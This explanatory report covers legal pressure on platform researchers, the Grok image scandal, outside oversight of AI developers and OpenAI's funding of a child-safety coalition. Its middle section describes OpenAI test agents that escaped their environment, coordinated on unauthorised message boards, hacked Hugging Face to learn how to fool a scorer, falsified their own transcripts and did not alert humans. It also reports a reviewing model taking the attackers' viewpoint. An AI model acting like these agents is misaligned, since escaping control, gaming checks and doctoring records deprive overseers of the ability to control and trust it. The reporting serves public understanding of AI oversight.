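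Despite his earlier signature, Bonta sued both the foundation and the corporation on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California Attorney General Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which also apply to companies that have never been charities. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has.

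OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of stock. Its board decides whether to give up that stock, and most of the board's members also govern the corporation. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, but the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to block the change.

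## Lawsuits, bans and visa rules against researchers

OpenAI subpoenaed documents from its critics. In July 2023, X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued one of its own critics, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), seeking tens of millions of dollars. CCDH is a nonprofit with offices in Washington and London that studies hateful and false posts and urges advertisers and regulators to act on its findings.

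### X's case against the Center

Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and soon restored tens of thousands of banned accounts. The Center disputed his claim that hate speech was falling. Its February 2023 report, *Toxic Twitter*, estimated that ten of the restored accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. A few weeks before the suit, the Center accused X of leaving up racist and antisemitic posts by paying subscribers, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Defeat Musk Suit Over Critical Reports*.

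X built its case on how the Center had obtained its data. When it opened an account in 2019, the Center had accepted terms that banned scraping, or copying data from a website with automated tools. *Toxic Twitter* named the scraping tool that the Center's researchers had used. X also said the Center had borrowed a login from the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch charity, to search posts through Brandwatch, a firm that X had licensed to analyse them. It claimed that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing the Center's publications.

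X called the reports misleading but did not sue for defamation. To win a defamation case, X would probably have had to prove that the Center knew its statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth. The Center's lawyers could also have demanded X's own records on hate speech.

The Center's methods deserve scrutiny. In 2021 it attributed almost two-thirds of anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people. Facebook replied that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on its service. The Center had counted anti-vaccine posts in a sample, while Facebook counted views of everything about vaccines, including official health advice. Neither figure shows what share of views of anti-vaccine content came from the twelve.

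No court examined whether the reports were accurate. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 under California's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are suits meant to punish or silence speech. Under that law, a defendant must first show that the claims arise from speech on a public issue. The judge then strikes the claims unless the plaintiff shows a reasonable probability of winning.

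In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California said that collecting data for a report is part of the speech that the law protects. X argued that it would have sued even if the Center had published nothing, but its lawyers conceded that it would then have had no losses to claim, because the Center's publications had caused all the lost advertising.

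X's contract claim failed because someone who breaks a contract normally owes only the losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made it. In 2019 the Center could not have known that Musk would buy Twitter and restore the accounts, or that advertisers would leave after reading about them. Breyer, who wrote that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," also dismissed a claim under the federal computer-fraud law and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024), refused to let X rewrite its complaint.

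The ruling gives other researchers limited protection. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the Center in court, had argued that the ban on scraping should be void because it harms the public interest. Breyer did not decide that question, so a platform that could show direct harm, such as overloaded servers, might still win a smaller claim. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, so the Center still needed lawyers after its win.

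### Deportation for "censorship"

The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, is a British citizen with an American wife and child. He received a visa for people of "extraordinary ability" in the last weeks of the first Trump administration and is now a permanent resident, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *He researches antisemitism for a living* (2026). In December 2025 the second Trump administration decided it could deport him.

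On 5 December the European Commission fined X €120 million, about $140 million, for breaking transparency rules. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Two weeks later he found Ahmed deportable, relying on a policy from May 2025 that restricts visas for foreigners who "censor" Americans. On 23 December he announced entry bans on Ahmed and four Europeans:

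- Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had warned Musk in 2024 of penalties for illegal content
- Clare Melford, whose organisation, the Global Disinformation Index, rated news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps targets of online abuse

Rubio accused all five of organising efforts to "coerce American platforms" into suppressing views they opposed. US law lets the secretary of state exclude or deport a foreigner whose presence would seriously harm foreign policy. The law normally bars doing so over lawful speech, but the secretary can override that protection if he personally finds a compelling foreign policy interest.

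The government's concern is reasonable when it involves foreign officials, who can use fines to make an American company delete posts that are legal in the United States. Breton once had that power. The others could only publish, campaign and complain, although their campaigns could lead advertisers to leave a platform.

Ahmed sued, and on 25 December a judge barred the government from detaining him without a hearing, according to Dawn's *Deportation of UK social media campaigner blocked* (2025). The Coalition for Independent Technology Research later challenged the whole policy, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended it in July in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). Judge James Boasberg found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by penalising only one side of a public debate, since it did not threaten foreigners who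 wanted platforms to remove fewer posts. The government's lawyer had told him that the policy applied only to people involved with a foreign government's censorship. When Boasberg asked how the five fitted that description, the lawyer said the government did not have the full records of those decisions.

Boasberg did not rule on any individual's deportation, so Ahmed still had to win his own case. In September 2026 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed it, writing that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She temporarily kept the order against his detention in place, and the Center asked her to extend it. Appeals courts disagree about whether such cases must first go through the immigration courts, which are part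 of the Justice Department. Mahmoud Khalil, whom the government wants to deport over pro-Palestinian protests, has asked the Supreme Court to settle the question (Reuters, 2026, *Anti-Israel activist Mahmoud Khalil asks US Supreme Court to hear immigration case*).

The policy affected researchers even without any deportations. The coalition, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, told the court that some noncitizen members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking publicly or made plans to leave the United States. It also suspended its in-person events there. Tagliasacchi and Snyder, two former externs at the institute that represents the coalition, write in *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (2026) that the policy pushed public work toward anonymity. The court's suspension of the policy may not reassure these researchers much, because a higher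 court could lift it.

### Three million images in eleven days

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, would alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated in January 2026 that Grok had made three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) repeats the estimate.

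The Center randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It judged about 65% of the sample to be sexualised and applied that share to the total. With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on about 100 images in the sample. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

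How the researchers classified the images affects the estimate more than chance does. They counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and they had to guess ages from appearance. They did not examine users' requests or the original photographs, so the estimate does not show how many images depicted real people who had not consented. It is good evidence that Grok was producing such material on a very large scale, but it is not a count of victims.

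X acted before the Center published its estimate on 22 January. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Press reports, victims' complaints and pressure from governments explain these changes better than the Center's work does. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations. The European Commission opened a formal case on 26 January, after the estimate appeared, but had already ordered X to preserve documents about Grok. Despite the restrictions, Grok produced sexualised images in February for Reuters reporters who had told it that the people shown had not consented.

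Grok had posted illegal images publicly, so the Center did not need to request any from the chatbot. It still had to collect thousands of posts from X, which had sued the Center over its earlier collection of posts.

### A disabled account, a subpoena and a Texas court

In August 2021, Facebook stopped a research project without going to court. It disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University, which also cut off their access to the company's public archive of advertisements. Their project, the Ad Observatory, had volunteers install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The extension also recorded why Facebook had chosen those users, information the archive left out.

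Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that an FTC privacy order required the company to act. Facebook had reason to be careful, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who passed on users' data. But the people who had not consented were mostly advertisers, and an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg two days later that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The dispute led researchers to form the coalition that later won the suspension of the visa policy.

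The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online disinformation, came under pressure from Congress and private litigants. A House subcommittee subpoenaed it in 2023, claiming that its research was censorship. Congress had a legitimate question, because during the 2020 election the Observatory and its partners had reported false posts to platforms while in contact with federal officials, who are not allowed to have lawful speech removed on the government's behalf.

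Stanford reportedly spent millions of dollars on the inquiries and lawsuits. Its Internet Observatory lost its funding and leaders and wound down in June 2024, although Stanford said work on child safety would continue. Two weeks later, the Supreme Court threw out a related case against federal officials because the plaintiffs had not shown that those officials caused the platforms to restrict their posts.

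X sued the left-leaning press watchdog Media Matters in November 2023 after it published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Musk had promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". X accused Media Matters of rigging the test by using an account that followed extremists and big brands, then refreshing the page until advertisements appeared beside extremist posts. If that is true, ordinary users would rarely have seen such combinations, and Media Matters should have told readers how it got the screenshots, but the advertisements did appear beside those posts.

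X was based in California and Media Matters in Washington, but X filed the suit in a federal court in Texas. The appeals court for that region does not apply state anti-SLAPP laws in federal cases, according to Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise*. Media Matters therefore could not use the defence that had got the case against the Center dismissed, and in August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss X's suit.

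Media Matters had already laid off about a dozen employees that May. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that the group's legal bills had reached about $15 million, including the cost of fighting government investigations. That is more than three times the Center's reported annual revenue of $4.2 million. Media Matters won some of these fights, but winning in court does not automatically recover a defendant's legal fees or bring back its staff. In 2025 a federal appeals court sided with Media Matters against the Texas attorney general and treated its reporting on X as a clear exercise of free speech.

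### Early dismissal, data access and a safe harbour

Anti-SLAPP laws can reduce these costs. In California's state courts, a defendant's anti-SLAPP motion halts evidence gathering until the judge rules, and a losing plaintiff usually pays the defendant's legal fees. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* explains that defendants in federal court can still recover fees, but evidence gathering does not stop automatically. Since October 2025, they also cannot appeal immediately if they lose the motion. A federal anti-SLAPP law would leave plaintiffs less to gain by choosing a favourable court. But if the law were very strong, someone with an honest claim could lose before seeing documents that they need and only the defendant has.

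No anti-SLAPP law would have restored the New York researchers' accounts, but Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses that problem for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Qualified researchers, including some at nonprofits, may use publicly accessible data to study risks to society. If a national regulator approves them, they can also request internal data, under detailed rules in force since October 2025. A platform may object that a request threatens security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Under these rules, Facebook could not have ended an approved project on its own.

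The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the State Department publicly cited a petition for researchers' access to platform data as one of the reasons for its December 2025 visa measures.

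Article 40 does not cover an AI model that a company sells directly to programmers. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts for testing such products. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter supporting the idea. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms still forbid users to bypass safeguards without permission. Both companies invite selected testers and pay for reports of some flaws, but they decide who may test what.

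Companies fear that criminals would pose as researchers, and they often cannot tell the two apart during testing. The proposal tries to solve this by setting conditions, such as reporting flaws to the company before publishing them and leaving other users' data alone. A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. In many countries, someone who tests whether a model will produce sexual images of children commits a crime if the model complies. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers do so legally. OpenAI and Anthropic also could not stop the State Department from refusing a visa to a foreign researcher because of what the tests found.

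## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

Researchers who test AI products without permission risk being sued and losing their accounts. Two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, examined this incident with OpenAI's permission, so they had to accept its terms. METR measures what advanced AI systems can do and whether they could cause catastrophes. Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control when their developers cannot trust them.

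### Seven questions and a right to redact

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the terms of their investigation along with its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices, the last on 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

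OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned, and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board that the agents had used to coordinate. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it.

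The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. METR had published similar versions of the first six. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which served its interests because a badly designed test shifts some of the blame. The answer was still useful because it showed that many of the hacking tasks were impossible to complete in the required way, and that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of those tasks.

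OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also ruled out these subjects:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
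- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how well OpenAI had investigated itself, and whether its planned fixes would help

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. A statement at the top says that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

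Readers would know from a change to that statement that something important was missing. Suppose the investigators had found that agents copied a customer's data, and OpenAI had deleted the paragraph. The two sides would first have looked for a vaguer description that both could accept. If they had failed, the investigators would have had to change the statement. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important.

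### The second and third visits

OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, asked for more, and received the full message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August.

During the second visit, the outside investigators tested how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Most of the attack was missing from the transcripts that OpenAI's staff had selected.

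On 3 August, Wijk and colleagues had proposed a broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, which was faster. After reading the second draft, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected with a simple search, similar to one the investigators had outlined. The investigators repeated the test on the new transcripts and linked 99 of 100 messages to OpenAI's agents.

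The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report written after the planned two days would have missed this. The investigators could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, but they could say in a published report that its evidence was incomplete, which probably gave the company a reason to provide more.

### What the investigators added

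OpenAI had described the message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. The investigators worked out that about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said at first that they broke in to steal solutions to the test, but within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers. They worried that the scorer would notice how they had got them.

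The difference matters because a developer can respond to agents that want to steal answers by protecting the answers better, but if agents want to hide how they got them, the developer also has to doubt its own records. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded, though only in small and obvious tests. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

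OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report covers the events before and after the attack, and that OpenAI admits in it that its monitoring failed to alert its researchers. The report leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The outside investigators did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

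The investigators' methods had a serious weakness. Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and there were too many to read by hand in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also made up about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. For example, it described one agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that this was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why individual agents acted as they did.

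### Whether consent rules out independence

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued in The Guardian that this kind of access is not enough. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their complaint that the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, has also argued that access granted by consent is not independent.

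The critics' best evidence is a footnote by the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, who write that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and they say this affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their conclusions.

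They nonetheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had let them in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice, though no law required it to. The public got an outside account only six weeks after the attack ended. If the first developer to open its records suffers more for it than one that keeps them closed, other developers will learn to keep theirs closed.

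The critics are right about independence, but the limits on the investigation's scope probably did more harm than the right to redact. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and the investigators could signal an important deletion, but they could do nothing about questions they had agreed not to ask. OpenAI's consent is also weak evidence of what another company would do, because a developer with a more damaging incident has more reason to refuse.

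### What a crash investigator can do

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after a plane crash |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to investigate | OpenAI has to agree | Federal law requires it |
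| Evidence | What OpenAI provides on request | Power to enter sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas |
| Keeping the evidence | Left to OpenAI | Operators must preserve wreckage and records |
| Scope | Agreed with OpenAI | Set by the board |
| The company's role in the report | Comments and redactions | May propose findings, but does not write or vote on the conclusions |
| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Congress |
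| Power to order changes | None | None, only recommendations |
| Time to publish | Six weeks after the attack ended | Often a year or more |

The board also relies on the companies it investigates. It makes manufacturers and airlines parties to an investigation because they know their aircraft best, but it sets the terms of their participation. In June 2024 it said Boeing had broken its rules by discussing an open investigation with reporters, and it cut off the company's access to investigative information. In the OpenAI investigation, only OpenAI could cut off anyone's access.

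American law also bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes companies less afraid of what investigators will write. A developer that invites METR in has no similar protection, so it has a reason to limit the questions.

Arnold and Llerena accept that developers have legitimate interests. They propose that investigations open only after clearly defined events, cover only the incident and protect some confidential information. A single agency would lead each investigation, and it could hire outside experts such as METR and take longer than six days.

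An investigator would also need a rule that makes companies report incidents, because an AI incident, unlike a plane crash, may be known only to the developer. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most of the cases in its definition involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, which a victim with weaker security staff might have missed, and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

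### METR's arrangements with other developers

METR's standard policy is to accept free use of the models but no payment for its assessments. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator can still lose its access. An evaluator with a paid contract that guaranteed access for three years could be blunter than an unpaid one that needs a new invitation each time.

METR has accepted confidentiality before. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The Hugging Face terms were better in one respect, because the investigators secured in advance the right to describe the scope and terms of their work.

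In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI agents that companies use internally might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately went against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what they had done. Asking several companies for access at once makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, and a company that refuses has to explain why its competitors agreed.

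After OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR described what a full investigation would require. Outsiders would run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper inquiry, the developer would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected this to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators had nearly complete transcripts and interviewed staff, but they had no access to the main model or the training data. They could therefore say what the agents had done and give evidence of why, but they could not say how the agents had come to behave that way.

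### What subpoenas added

State attorneys general acted before the outside report appeared on 26 August. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry that also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had followed, a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring.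 An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the incident cannot have prompted it.

Bonta's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, deals largely with matters that OpenAI had kept out of the outside investigation. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his lawyers allege that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. They call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, they say, OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

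California also has evidence on whether the incident was part of a pattern. Its complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These were the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on its claims.

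California's investigations have been contentious despite the state's legal powers. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If a company refuses to provide information, a state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, whereas METR could only have reported OpenAI's refusal.

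Investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That financial stake makes the suit more notable, though it may also make the state reluctant to seek remedies that would drive OpenAI away.

OpenAI cited the outside investigation in its defence. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, listed the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps the company had taken since the attack. Opening its records to outsiders does count in OpenAI's favour, but the investigation does not answer the state's main allegations, because the investigators had agreed not to judge the company's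 safeguards.

### Embedded evaluators and paid auditors

Developers have also offered more regular access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside a developer instead of visiting after an incident. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

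Researchers at OpenAI told the METR and Redwood team that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An embedded evaluator who read the training records that month might have raised the alarm two months before the attack, if OpenAI had shared those records. But a pledge to embed evaluators leaves the developer free to choose them, decide what they may see and end the arrangement. Its value will depend on whether evaluators can publish without approval and whether a company must publicly explain why it dismissed one.

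Laws can take some of these choices away from developers, but SB 53 does little of this. It requires large developers to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois and California have since turned to outside audits. A law that requires audits can still let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

American public companies already choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting what other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and created a national board to inspect audit firms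 and punish bad work. Companies still pay their auditors, but the auditors now also answer to the board. The White House accord, under which each AI developer hires its own auditor, has no equivalent board.

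## Who pays the watchdogs: OpenAI's child-safety coalition and other funding ties

In early 2026 several child-safety groups backed a campaign for AI rules without knowing that OpenAI was paying for it. By contrast, American investors can look up which firm audits a public company and how much the company pays the auditor.

### Rival ballot measures

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that later tested ChatGPT's teenage mode, had co-sponsored it. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Newsom feared that the bill might in practice ban minors from using chatbots at all. Common Sense Media blamed the companies in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* and promised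 to try again in 2026. Newsom did sign a milder bill, by Senator Steve Padilla, that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to AI.

California's voters can also pass laws themselves, if enough of them sign a petition to put a proposal on the ballot. Common Sense Media filed a proposal that autumn with provisions similar to the vetoed bill's. In December OpenAI filed a competing one that mostly repeated Padilla's law, according to CalMatters. Under both proposals, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so a parent who voted for both could have helped the weaker one override the stronger.

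On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI accepted several duties missing from its own version, including independent safety audits. Chatbot companies would have to estimate users' ages, and could not aim advertising at children or encourage them to depend emotionally on a chatbot. Common Sense Media gave up a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexual talk. It also gave up a right for private parties to sue, leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports. OpenAI already faced several lawsuits over users' suicides and delusions, so it had an obvious interest in dropping the right to sue.

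Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate". In Common Sense Media's announcement (2026), its founder, Jim Steyer, said that competing measures would have confused voters and that he would use every route available, including the legislature. His caution was reasonable, since a nonprofit that fought OpenAI at the ballot might have ended up with nothing. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful ballot measure that freed them from a state employment law.

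Other advocates thought Steyer had settled for too little. In February two groups that had sponsored earlier AI bills, CITED and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter against the measure. They objected that it covered only "severe harms" and left out emotional distress. John Bennett of CITED also complained that Steyer had negotiated alone, without the advocates who had worked together on the vetoed bill. He said any later change would need two-thirds of the legislature, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law of its kind, but did not address the objections directly.

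### Emails that left out OpenAI

OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. Its lawyers had set up a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, and disclosed the company's role to the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), signed on 22 January by Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI policy executive, gives the committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But few people check campaign filings before they answer an email, so people the coalition emailed could miss the company's role.

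On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that groups the coalition had approached did not know who was behind it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeats the newspaper's finding that OpenAI was the only funder and that the coalition's website did not mention the company. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, gives more details from the Standard's report. Emails to the groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in small print on an attached flyer. Emails in March asked groups to endorse a list of principles on AI and children and did not name OpenAI.

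The coalition launched on 17 March with 14 member organisations. Two resigned when they learned about OpenAI's funding, and a third first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out earlier and declined to join. Wilkins quotes him in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* as saying he did not want OpenAI "to write their own rules for how they interact with children". The headline overstates the case by implying that OpenAI had secretly paid for the groups' own work, when the coalition wanted to use their names.

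The principles were vague and hardly controversial, so the groups had probably not endorsed anything they opposed. The harm was to lawmakers and the public, who could mistake a company's campaign for a movement of independent advocates. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, the television station NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, which seems to get the relationship backwards.

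The French report *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* says that members of the coalition and an OpenAI executive told the Standard they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and children's safety. That may well have been their aim, but it does not explain the emails. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI had also subpoenaed its critics' donor lists, which O'Leary defended as a way to expose conflicts of interest.

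Gizmodo and Zukas suspect another motive. Sam Altman also chairs a company that sells identity checks, and a law requiring age checks could bring it customers. Nobody has produced evidence that this influenced the campaign, and the measure's limits on lawsuits gave OpenAI a stronger reason to want it.

### From the ballot to Adam's Law

After Common Sense Media met the ballot measure's opponents in February, the backers put the measure on hold and took their proposals to the legislature. The Standard's article came out weeks later, so it cannot have caused the retreat. The advocates' objections probably had more influence, although Steyer had said in January that he would rather have lawmakers act and save the cost of a campaign. In March a wider group of organisations still wanted OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), which signed their letter, said the measure limited families' ability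 to sue and let a company write the rules for harms it had caused.

In September Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, the bill that the legislature passed instead. It keeps much of the January deal, including the independent audits. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates users from friends and family. CITED had objected that the ballot measure neglected this kind of harm.

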